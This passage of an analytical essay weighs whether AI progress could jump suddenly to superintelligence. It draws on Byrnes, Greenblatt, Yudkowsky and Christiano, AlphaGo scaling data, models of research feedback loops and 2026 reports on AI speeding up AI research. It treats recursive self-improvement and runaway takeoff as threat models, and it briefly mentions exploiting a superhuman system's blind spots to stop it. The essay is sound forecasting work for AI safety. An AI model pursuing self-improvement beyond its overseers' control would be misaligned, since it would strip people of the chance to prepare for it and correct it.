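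Yudkowsky also doubted that money ensures that every good idea is found. Financial markets have far more participants than AI research and very strong incentives, yet in his view they reacted late to Covid and to trouble in the mortgage market. He also thought a core research team often gains little from growing beyond about 50 people, so a company can't simply buy the missing insight.

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, said that whether an algorithm can reason at a human level with little computing power is a fact about the physical world, and that the history of ship sizes has no bearing on it. Carl Shulman, who was closer to Christiano on this point, answered that history is evidence of how people discover things. Thousands or millions of people have contributed to technology, including computer science, he said, and their discoveries have mostly been small enough to average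 out. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how anyone who gives such a jump more than a 5% chance can avoid giving 5% to countless startups with plausible plans to revolutionize their industries.

Bensinger seems right that we can't learn from ship sizes whether the algorithm exists, and Shulman seems right that history is evidence about how people would find it. But Christiano's argument depends on how the field is defined. AI as a whole is an enormous industry, but research on brain-like learning methods is a much smaller field, and by Christiano's own rule, jumps happen in small fields. He could reply that companies would start working on such a method as soon as it showed promise, but Byrnes expects the promise to become visible only when it is almost too late.

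### Are Byrnes's exceptions like AI?

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives exceptions to the rule that people rarely overlook a very profitable breakthrough: wheeled suitcases, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. A mathematician at Anthropic proved it with AI in November 2026. The AI design Byrnes envisions would have to meet three conditions at once: many people have a reason to look for it, it costs little to make once somebody knows how, and it has a large effect soon afterwards.

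| Exception | Did many people have a reason to look? | Cheap once known? | Large effect within a few years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled suitcase | Yes, every luggage maker | Yes | No, a convenience |
| Torpedo bat | Yes, every professional team | Yes | No, at most a small advantage |
| Bitcoin | A few, mostly cryptographers | Yes | No |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Hardly anyone before 1939 | No | Yes |

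The suitcase and the bat show that competitors can miss something obvious for decades. The bat is the better example, because teams pay players millions for slightly better hitting. The new design required no new science. It just moves some of the wood to the part of the barrel where a batter most often hits the ball. But a small gain like this is easier to overlook than a huge one.

Bitcoin is closer to Byrnes's story. Somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto combined ideas that had mostly existed since the 1990s, and the result ran on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky used it against Christiano too, pointing out that a year earlier, no cryptocurrency with 95% of the same ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. Yet bitcoin's effect on the world was gradual. In 2010 somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas, and it took more than a decade for all bitcoins together to be worth a trillion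 dollars.

The nuclear chain reaction is the only one of the four with an effect on the scale Byrnes has in mind. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people usually compare AI to the reactor, not to the power of the bomb. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. Over 10,000 rounds, the reaction shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 if every 1,000 splits cause 999 more, and grows by about the same factor if they cause 1,001, so a tiny change in the reactor determines whether it does almost nothing or runs away.

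But the first reactor ran only four years after chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went on building factories and producing the material for the bombs. Byrnes expects his design to need only about one gaming graphics card, so it would have to combine Bitcoin's low cost with the bomb's impact, which none of his examples does.

### What should we compare AI with?

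If a new AI design is like a scientific insight, sudden jumps are possible but uncommon. Grace estimated at a glance that the twentieth century had about 70 advances in basic science as important as the new superconductors. Only two of them, or 3%, appear among the ten large, robust jumps. Penicillin, another of the 70, didn't put the fall in US syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of trend. But most of the 70 probably gave people no new ability straight away, so the rate would be higher for insights that did.

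Progress in large industries looks much smoother. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in the performance of telecommunications between 1840 and 2015, even though engineers went from telegraph wires to optical fibre. This is good evidence that a new paradigm doesn't have to bring a jump.

Progress in algorithms can be far less smooth, because a better algorithm works at once on computers that people already own. The fast Fourier transform, which became widely known in 1965, splits a signal into its frequencies. For *n* measurements, the obvious method takes about *n*² steps and the fast one about *n* log2(*n*). With a million measurements, the obvious method takes about a trillion steps and the fast one about 20 million, which is 50,000 times fewer. Changes to how neural networks learn gave much smaller gains when researchers first tested them.

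AI belongs to all three groups, so we can't settle the question by choosing one. Shah's approach seems the most sensible. He started from about 5% and was prepared to raise it if AGI involved something as new as nuclear physics was to people who only knew chemical explosives. He saw no sign of that. Byrnes would say the brain is such a sign, but the brain is only evidence that other ways to learn exist, not that people will discover one all at once.

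### Does the investment boom count against a sudden jump?

Greenblatt's two-to-one update towards gradual progress means that the investment boom was about twice as likely if the gradual story is true as if the sudden story is true, for example 80% against 40%. The ratio isn't larger because a boom could also happen if the sudden story is true.

Yudkowsky's version should probably lose more than that. In 2021, Christiano predicted that spending on AI and computer hardware research would reach trillions of dollars before AI took over its own development, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending has since moved much closer to what Christiano predicted. However, Yudkowsky also said that AI companions could be a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years, so he did expect some people to make a lot of money first.

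The boom is much weaker evidence against Byrnes. He thinks LLMs can be very useful and still be the wrong route to superintelligence, so companies' investment in them shouldn't surprise him. Greenblatt himself believes more computing power and research make a sudden jump more plausible. Many of the chips companies have bought to run LLMs could also run a new design.

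## Would the first working version already surpass people?

For a sudden takeoff, the first working version would have to be superhuman, or become superhuman within weeks. Developers could find a much better design suddenly and still need years to make it useful, as engineers did with aeroplanes after 1903. One reason to expect such rapid success is that developers could combine the new design with everything AI can already do. Another, from Byrnes, is that a design that learns as the brain does would look useless until it was almost finished. Greenblatt disagrees with Byrnes in a long reply, largely about how much computing power the first version would need.

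### Adding one missing ability to an LLM

LLMs already surpass people in some ways. A single model knows more about medicine, law and history than any one person, can work with hundreds of pages of text at once, and writes faster than anyone can type. According to the overhang argument, if LLMs lack only one ability that people have, such as learning on the job, then the first AI with that ability would be "born superhuman", because it would also have an LLM's knowledge, working memory and speed.

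A modest improvement in one ability can make a big difference to results. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if the AI gets any of them wrong.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the project |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the AI's success rate per step from 80% to 99% turns almost certain failure on a long project into probable success. But anyone who also used the AI for shorter projects would have some warning, because at 80% per step it already finishes about half of all three-step projects.

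An AI that only matched people in the quality of its work would still do far more of it. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates what a company would have once AI could do all of its AI research. He imagines 20,000 copies, each about as good as the tenth-best human researcher and 50 times as fast. The speed comes from working day and night (a factor of 3), thinking faster (5), coordinating better (2), and adjusting how much computation each task gets (2). These factors multiply to 60, which he rounds down to 50. Together, the copies would do the work of a million researchers.

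AI can use most of these advantages before it reaches human level, which weakens the overhang argument. An LLM that is worse than a mathematician at judging which ideas are promising can make up for it by trying a thousand of them. By the time somebody adds the missing ability, LLMs may already be doing a lot of the work that the overhang was supposed to unlock, which would make the jump smaller. The new ability would also probably be poor at first. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expects a new paradigm to bring a sudden gain in usefulness, but thinks its memory and continual learning will start out bad and improve gradually.

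Reasoning models are the closest thing to a real test of this, since developers added a new ability to LLMs that already knew a great deal. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that the gain was equivalent to using about ten times more training compute. That's a lot for one new ability, but o1 was still far from superhuman. One example can't rule out a much larger gain from a system that really learned on the job.

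### Why a brain-like design might look useless until late

Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on LLMs. He thinks they became useful early because imitating human text gave them human knowledge with almost no extra work. A design that doesn't imitate has to work everything out from scratch, so LLMs will be better than it at nearly everything for most of its development, and hardly anyone will care about it. Byrnes compares this stage to probabilistic programming, a branch of AI with a few niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters.

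The design becomes clearly relevant to AGI when it can, for example, help with AI research, open up large new markets, or strike people as intelligent. Byrnes argues that any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from reaching this point, because by then it must already use language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't. After that, its developers can give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, copy it, and merge what the copies have learned.

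He guesses that getting from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, and zero to two years of calendar time. By his account, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence. Thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would finish in 11 days if they could divide the work perfectly.

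Byrnes uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that can figure things out, so it needn't have learned every subject by the end of its training. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency when first asked, then spend a day reading and experimenting and come to understand it more deeply than any expert. He expects training from random weights to adult human level to take perhaps a couple of weeks. Fitting a 20-year childhood into two weeks would require learning about 500 times faster, which he thinks could come from faster calculation and many copies learning in parallel.

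Much of this depends on the claim that the obstacles to making an AI useful are the same as the obstacles to making it superintelligent. Another commenter asked why a design couldn't need a lot of work to become useful and then a lot more to become superintelligent. If the brain relies on 20 separate innovations, an AI with half of them might be an AGI that is very expensive to run, or one that is about as capable as an unskilled worker. Byrnes has given no strong reason to rule out either. His guess of 0 to 30 person-years follows from his belief in a simple core of intelligence, so it is no more certain than that belief.

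### Would a weak version come first?

Evolution built the brain through small changes that were each useful, so weak versions of a brain-like design can probably exist. But engineers don't have to add the parts in the same order. Another commenter compared this to the steam engine, which people developed step by step from cruder machines. Someone who copies a modern engine piece by piece, however, may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place.

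The same commenter suggested that rats may already have all the fundamental ideas. Much of what evolution added between rats and humans could be things like extra blood vessels, which an AI doesn't need. To get from rat-level to human-level AI, a researcher might only have to change one number in the program and buy more chips. A rat-level AI would be a weak first version, but it couldn't do any office work, so the public might get very little warning.

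Greenblatt thinks developers would get useful results earlier by training the new design partly by imitation. They could train it on the best human data with 10^26 FLOP, about five times GPT-4's training compute, and also let it learn in its own way. Byrnes answers that if Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means, while an LLM trained on Bob's words becomes more likely to repeat them in the same situation. Byrnes expects that forcing Alice to repeat Bob's words this way would hinder her learning. Being able to predict what Bob would say does help her, but that isn't the same as automatically saying it herself.

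Byrnes therefore expects a mixture to be no better than an LLM, and probably worse. He adds that this wouldn't affect his prediction, which covers only the period after the new design does impressive things that LLMs can't. Greenblatt replies that people do learn by imitation, and that the brain's method doesn't have to use human data as long as developers can find a way to use that data.

Greenblatt's reply is more convincing, because developers have already combined the two successfully. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the first version of AlphaGo learned from 30 million positions from games between human experts, then improved by playing against itself. A later version did better without any human data, so imitation wasn't necessary. But the version that started by imitating people was the first to beat a top player.

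### What would slow it down?

The advantages that Byrnes lists for a superhuman AI, such as speed, size and copying, could all appear before AI reaches human level and make up for weaknesses elsewhere. Byrnes accepts that this may be true of any one of them, but he says it can't be true of them all. For progress to be slow, he argues, some bottleneck would have to let the new design do impressive things but still keep it from superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that bottleneck would be. He also thinks researchers who got stuck could look for missing tricks in the 100,000 or so papers that describe the brain in great detail.

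Greenblatt thinks the bottleneck is efficiency. He expects the new design to need about 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime when it first matches top experts, and to be better than people at some tasks by then. Making it as efficient as the brain would take a long time. If a lifetime takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, as he estimates, the first such system would take 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 15 times as much as GPT-4.

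He also estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost roughly $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. A thousand times as much compute would have cost $200 million in 2025, which a large AI company could afford but a hobbyist couldn't. He therefore expects somebody with a big cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

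Byrnes's new design would need far less compute. His estimate rests mostly on his views about which calculations the brain performs, and he doesn't defend it in the post. At 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, ten H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would need about two months. Finishing in two weeks would take around 40 chips, still a very small cluster.

A thousandfold gain in efficiency could take years. At Epoch AI's estimate for LLMs, a factor of 3 a year, it would take a little over six years. At MIRI's guess for catch-up progress, a factor of 20 a year, it would take 2.3 years. Catch-up progress is the right comparison here because the less efficient version would already exist. With MIRI's range of 2 to 200, it could take anywhere from about 16 months to ten years.

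Byrnes thinks people would deal with inefficiency early, while the design still seemed irrelevant. He argues that nobody would start a year-long training run if a few months of work could make it much shorter. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he guesses that adapting the software to the hardware could make a hasty first implementation perhaps 20 times faster. He estimates that better learning algorithms since 2018 have contributed a factor of less than 10, so multiplying the two gives at most about 200. That isn't far below Greenblatt's 1,000, so Byrnes and Greenblatt may disagree more about when someone will close the gap than about its size.

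If researchers make the design efficient before it does anything impressive, the first impressive version could be cheap and close to superintelligent. If they make it efficient only afterwards, a big company will probably have an expensive and fairly mediocre version first. The second order, Greenblatt's, seems more natural, since companies with plenty of money don't usually wait for a technology to become cheap. But they have to notice the design first. If it performs worse than LLMs in every small experiment, nobody will spend $200 million on it, and the few people who believe in it will have to make it work on the chips they can afford.

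### What happened in Go

Byrnes compares his new design to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled person, but very little more to make it strongly superhuman.

Go was hard for computers because a player has about 250 possible moves at each turn. From 2006 on, the best programs estimated who was ahead by playing out many random games from the current position. They reached amateur level, then stalled below professional strength for years. According to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019), most Go researchers outside DeepMind didn't expect a champion-level program soon.

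The ratings below come from *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) and use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games out of 11.

| Program | When it played or was announced | Approximate Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | before AlphaGo | 1,900 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | October 2015 | 3,100 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,700 |
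| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,800 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | October 2017 | over 5,000 |

AlphaGo Zero started from random play, given only the rules of Go. Greenblatt estimates from its training curve that between hours 15 and 40 it rose from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player (an Elo rating of 2,400) to somewhat above the best (4,000). AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 after three days.

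AlphaZero then used much the same method for several games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

These results are the best evidence for Byrnes's view. Once the method worked, a program that learned without imitation passed the top of the human range in about a day, with no new ideas added during training. But slower, less elegant methods had surpassed people before either program did. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol 19 months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, and computers had been beating world chess champions since 1997.

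In a fuller version of the comparison, which he admitted was imperfect, Byrnes told Greenblatt that LLMs are like the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new design is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this implies a different future from the one Byrnes predicts. If the comparison held, LLMs would first automate a substantial part of human work, and then a new design would overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources.

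Greenblatt is right about what happened in Go. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* traces some of AlphaGo's main ideas, including learning from self-play, to work from the 1990s. The scale of the computing power and human effort behind DeepMind's program set it apart. Other groups also needed large clusters at first. According to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), ELF OpenGo, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, took two weeks on 2,000 graphics chips, or 28,000 chip-days, to become superhuman.

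Later work made training much more efficient. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that KataGo, another open-source program, beat ELF OpenGo after only 513 chip-days. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) puts KataGo's advantage in learning efficiency at about 50-fold. Some of that came from changes that apply only to Go, such as training the network to predict who would own each point on the board. The paper's only author is David Wu, so the work probably took no more than a few person-years. That fits Byrnes's belief that a small effort can bring large gains, though here the gains came after a big company had shown that the method worked.

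Go is also unusually easy to learn without imitation. A computer can simulate the game perfectly and determine with certainty who won, and bad moves do no harm. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days of training, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. No such simulator exists for running a company or testing a drug, where an AI may have to wait months to find out whether it was right. Byrnes could answer that people learn these things from far fewer attempts, so an AI that learned as they do wouldn't need a simulator. But AlphaGo Zero didn't learn that way, so its speed is little evidence of how fast such an AI would learn.

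An AI can play a game at a superhuman level and still have large gaps in its skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs that were trained to defeat the Go AI KataGo and succeeded by exploiting its blind spots. The first version of a new design might likewise surpass people on average and still fail in ways that its developers could use to stop it.

### How much compute separates a skilled person from a superhuman AI?

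Greenblatt tries to measure the distance in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely a group varies. In a normal distribution, someone 2 standard deviations above the median is better than about 98% of people. The best Go player in the world would be around 4.5 above the median player. Greenblatt calls a player "strongly superhuman" at 3 above the best human, or 7.5 above the median. A skilled player who starts at 2 above the median would have to improve by 5.5 standard deviations to reach that level.

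How much more compute this takes depends on how far AI improves each time its effective compute grows tenfold. Greenblatt estimates that rate in three ways.

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 standard deviations on five exams with known human scores, and it had 10 to 30 times more effective compute. That suggests a gain of about 1 standard deviation per tenfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 show similar gains from one model to the next in programming and mathematics contests. Greenblatt's best guess for AI that already matches top experts is 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, with very wide error bars.

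AlphaGo Zero's climb from an Elo rating of 2,400 to 4,000 is about 1.9 standard deviations if there are between 100,000 and a million players. The climb took just under three times as much training, which implies about 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase in training. Greenblatt uses a range of 2 to 4 because progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast.

**Brain size.** People whose brains are 12% larger than average (one standard deviation) score about 0.3 standard deviations higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in brain size is about 20 successive increases of 12%, so at that rate it would add 6 standard deviations of IQ. If a tenfold increase in compute allows only about a threefold increase in network size, with the rest used to train on more data, the gain falls to 3 standard deviations. Both estimates extrapolate very far from small differences between people,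 and some of those differences probably have other causes, such as ageing.

The AlphaGo Zero figure may still be too high. In the board game Hex, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) found that strength rises smoothly with compute, without the sudden jumps that might indicate a key insight. Its results suggest that a program with ten times more compute wins about 10 games out of 11, a gain of 400 Elo points. At that rate, gaining 1,600 points would take 10,000 times more compute, not three times. Hex is a much simpler game, so this rate may not apply to Go, but it comes from comparing separately trained programs, which is a fairer test than following a single run.

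To convert compute into time, we need to know how fast effective compute is growing. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that training compute grows 3.5-fold a year and that better algorithms multiply this by another 4.5. Effective compute would then grow about 16-fold a year, or tenfold every ten months. Replacing the 4.5 with MIRI's 20 gives 70-fold a year, but MIRI's figure is a rate for catching up to existing capabilities and is probably too high for reaching new ones.

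| Standard deviations per tenfold | Tenfold increases needed for 5.5 | Increase in effective compute | Time at 16× a year | Time at 70× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (brain size, high) | 0.9 | 8× | 9 months | 6 months |
| 4 (AlphaGo Zero, high) | 1.4 | 24× | 14 months | 9 months |
| 2 (AlphaGo Zero, low) | 2.8 | 560× | 27 months | 18 months |
| 1.2 (Greenblatt's best guess) | 4.6 | 38,000× | 46 months | 30 months |

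None of these times is short enough for a takeoff within weeks. Greenblatt can easily imagine AI improving by 4 to 6 standard deviations with each tenfold increase once it reaches human level. He thinks this could take it through the human range in months or perhaps weeks, but considers it plausible rather than likely.

The table assumes that the new design already uses as much compute as anyone can give it. If the first skilled version trained on only ten chips, as Byrnes expects, its developers wouldn't have to wait for new data centres. A 24-fold increase would take 240 chips and a 560-fold increase 5,600, and many companies could provide either number within days. Even Greenblatt's best guess would take 380,000 chips, fewer than the largest AI companies have.

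If the first skilled version instead cost $200 million to train, the same 24-fold and 560-fold increases would cost about $5 billion and $110 billion at the same prices. The $110 billion run would have to wait for cheaper chips or better algorithms, and until then the system would be very capable but not far beyond people. A rise within weeks is therefore plausible mainly if the first skilled version is cheap to train, and the only evidence for that is a disputed estimate of how much the brain computes.

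## Would AI that does AI research speed up the takeoff?

AI that does all AI research would probably make AI progress at least two or three times faster. It is much less certain to cause a runaway, in which each improvement comes sooner than the last. A new design would make a runaway more likely if it opened up new, easy improvements or let experiments run on little compute.

Bostrom describes the speed of AI progress as effort divided by difficulty. A better design lowers the difficulty, while AI that does research raises the effort, because a company can add researchers by running more copies. But difficulty also changes as AI gets better, and if it rises as fast as effort does, AI will improve no faster than before.

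### When does the loop run away?

The usual model of research links software efficiency, *A*, to all the research done so far, *E*. Software efficiency is how much AI ability a company gets from a given amount of compute.

*A* = *E*^*r*

The parameter *r* measures the returns to research. As Anson Ho explains in his newsletter for Epoch AI, *r* is 1 if doubling the total research doubles efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples efficiency.

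Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. If *r* is 2, twice as many researchers have 1.41 times as much work to do, so the doubling takes 71% as long as the last one. If *r* is 0.5, they have four times as much work, so it takes twice as long.

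The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make AI about 1,000 times more efficient.

| *r* | Time for the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 years | 510 years |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 20 months |

The loop fizzles out if *r* is below 1 and speeds up if *r* is above 1. In the second case, infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite time, so the model must stop applying at some point. Even with *r* at 2, the first two doublings take ten months, though the eleventh takes less than a week. A takeoff of this kind therefore starts slowly enough for people to see it coming.

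Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Ho points out that they rely on an old figure for software progress, a factor of 3 a year, and says that his own best guess, a factor of 10, would raise *r* several-fold. But the model measures progress in doublings, so the increase is only about twofold, from 1.6 doublings a year to 3.3. Using Ho's figure would put many of the estimates above 1. However, he also thinks the estimates credit research with gains that came from using more chips.

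### How a new design changes the model

If someone found a design that made AI eight times more efficient overnight, a loop with *r* at 0.8, which would normally gradually slow down, would immediately gain three doublings that would otherwise have taken 22 months.

If the new design only raises the level, further improvements are as hard as they would have been at that level without it. The next doubling takes ten months and the one after that takes a year. The world loses almost two years of preparation time, but the loop slows down just as before.

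But if the new design comes with its own stock of easy improvements, the next doubling is as easy as the first. With eight times as many AI researchers working on it, it takes about three weeks instead of six months. Five doublings take five and a half months instead of three and a half years. That would be a fast takeoff even though *r* is below 1 and the loop never runs away.

How long the speedup lasted would depend on how much easy improvement was available. Byrnes estimates that the easy improvements to the transformer were worth less than a factor of 10, or at most a little over three doublings. If the next design is similar, AI researchers might use up the easy improvements in a few months and then slow down. Byrnes would say this is enough, because he expects the new design to need very little improvement to become superintelligent.

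A new design could also make experiments cheaper. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a company that suddenly has a million of them will not have a million times as many chips. A simple way to model this is to treat labour (*L*) and experiment compute (*C*) as equally important, so that research output is *L*^0.5 × *C*^0.5. Four times as much labour on the same chips then produces only twice as much research. The loop now runs away only if *r* is above 2. If experiments need less compute and output is closer to *L*^0.8 × *C*^0.2, an *r* above 1.25 is enough. (These thresholds are a bit too high, since more efficient software makes experiments cheaper too.)

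Byrnes's design would be an extreme case. If 40 chips can train it to human level in two weeks, a company with 100,000 chips could do 2,500 complete training runs at the same time. AI researchers would still have to wait two weeks for each run to finish, however fast they could think.

### Would a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Experiments are only part of the compute problem. Many of the biggest past efficiency gains grew with the size of the training run, so researchers might not find or benefit from such gains if training runs stopped growing.

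In 2025, Josephson and his colleagues reviewed changes to language models since 2017 and tested some of them on a network with 165 million weights. Three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. But Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the total historical gain to changes that need a lot of compute to be worthwhile, mostly the transformer and its derivatives. An AI workforce with no new chips might therefore find many small improvements but miss the large ones.

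Tom Davidson, who studies how fast a takeoff might be, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also noted that algorithms kept improving even as fewer groups could afford the largest training runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is enormous by the standards of a few years ago. His reply answers the objection but weakens his own case, because it means companies already have enough chips to test many ideas at a useful scale.

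Ho reached a similar conclusion to Josephson's. He thinks an explosion is less likely than he used to, but still sees about a 15% chance that software becomes 100,000 times more efficient within a year of automation. That gain would take five years at his estimate of today's pace. He adds that the shortage of chips may matter less for improvements in training data, because automated researchers could write better practice problems for the next model without a bigger training run.

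Forethought argues that scale-dependence could count for or against an explosion. It could count against one because past progress looks much slower with compute held fixed. If the future is like the past, progress on a fixed stock of chips will be slow too.

But scale-dependence is also a reason to doubt that the future will be like the past. Forethought describes pools of algorithms that become available as compute grows. Someone working with 10^18 FLOP could never have discovered an idea that only helps at 10^27, and the pool at 10^27 might be much richer. If companies build enough chips for training runs of 10^32 FLOP before AI takes over research, the AI could find many algorithms that are out of reach today.

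This second argument seems especially relevant to new designs. Leading companies have used most of their largest training runs on transformers, so designs that need that much compute to perform well are probably less explored than small ones. AI systems doing research could try some of them on existing chips. Even if the supply of chips were fixed, it is very large, so the loop could run for a while before it ran out of designs worth trying at that scale.

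### What happened in 2026?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, looking at internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Growth in training compute did not explain the change, and the team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

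The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim.

If the pace really has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Effective compute grows through more chips and better software. If each normally contributes half of the growth and chips keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally,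 that takes nine times as much labour. Cotra puts the required increase in labour at 4 to 9 times.

Easy improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so help has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now multiplies research labour by about 10. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12. Cotra compares this to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, which is much more useful than giving each of them nine assistants.

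If the true acceleration is less than a doubling, the same arithmetic gives a far smaller increase in labour. For a 1.4-fold acceleration, software has to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes about 3.2 times as much labour. A 1.1-fold acceleration takes only 1.4 times as much. The 10-fold figure assumes a doubling, and the staff's informal estimate is weak evidence for that.

Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, largely agrees and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

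Davidson is more cautious in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), where he breaks the loop into three steps: better AI does more research labour, more labour leads to more total research effort, and more effort leads to better AI. He now thinks the first step is much stronger than he had believed. The second step also depends on compute. Some economists expected a shortage of compute to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour. A doubling of the pace rules that out, but it doesn't rule out a shortage that starts to matter later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

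He attributes part of the recent acceleration to AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning. In Bostrom's terms, that part came from lower difficulty. It is a mild real example of a new method speeding up progress without any self-improvement. But AI was also taking on more of the work at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Davidson concludes that a runaway "could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, a pace he thinks is more than the world can handle. At that pace, a six-year takeoff would take two or three years.

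METR also tried to measure the help directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task with a clear score, and it compared Fable 5 with an older model rather than with no AI.

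### Is the pace itself increasing?

In a runaway, doubling times would keep getting shorter. Kinniment and colleagues reported that the length of software tasks AI completes with a 50% success rate doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about seven working weeks. But METR's earlier chart showed a doubling time of about four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the pace has increased by only about a tenth.

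That is hardly more than the uncertainty in the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with more realistic assumptions about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by up to 10%. The task lengths could also be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The chart shows very fast exponential growth, which we would expect from a loop with *r* near 1, but also from companies steadily adding chips and staff.

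AI does less well on real research work than on tests. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the tasks its research staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. That is close to the 50% success rate METR uses as its standard, but on tasks roughly a tenth as long as those in METR's results. The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, the lengths extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

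This probably has to do with what a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. If AI can run experiments quickly but can't tell which are worth running, human judgement becomes the bottleneck, and more copies of the AI won't help much.

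In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported Google DeepMind's finding that AI had not significantly sped up the company's progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed one model's unusually high score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment. On 29 November, however, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

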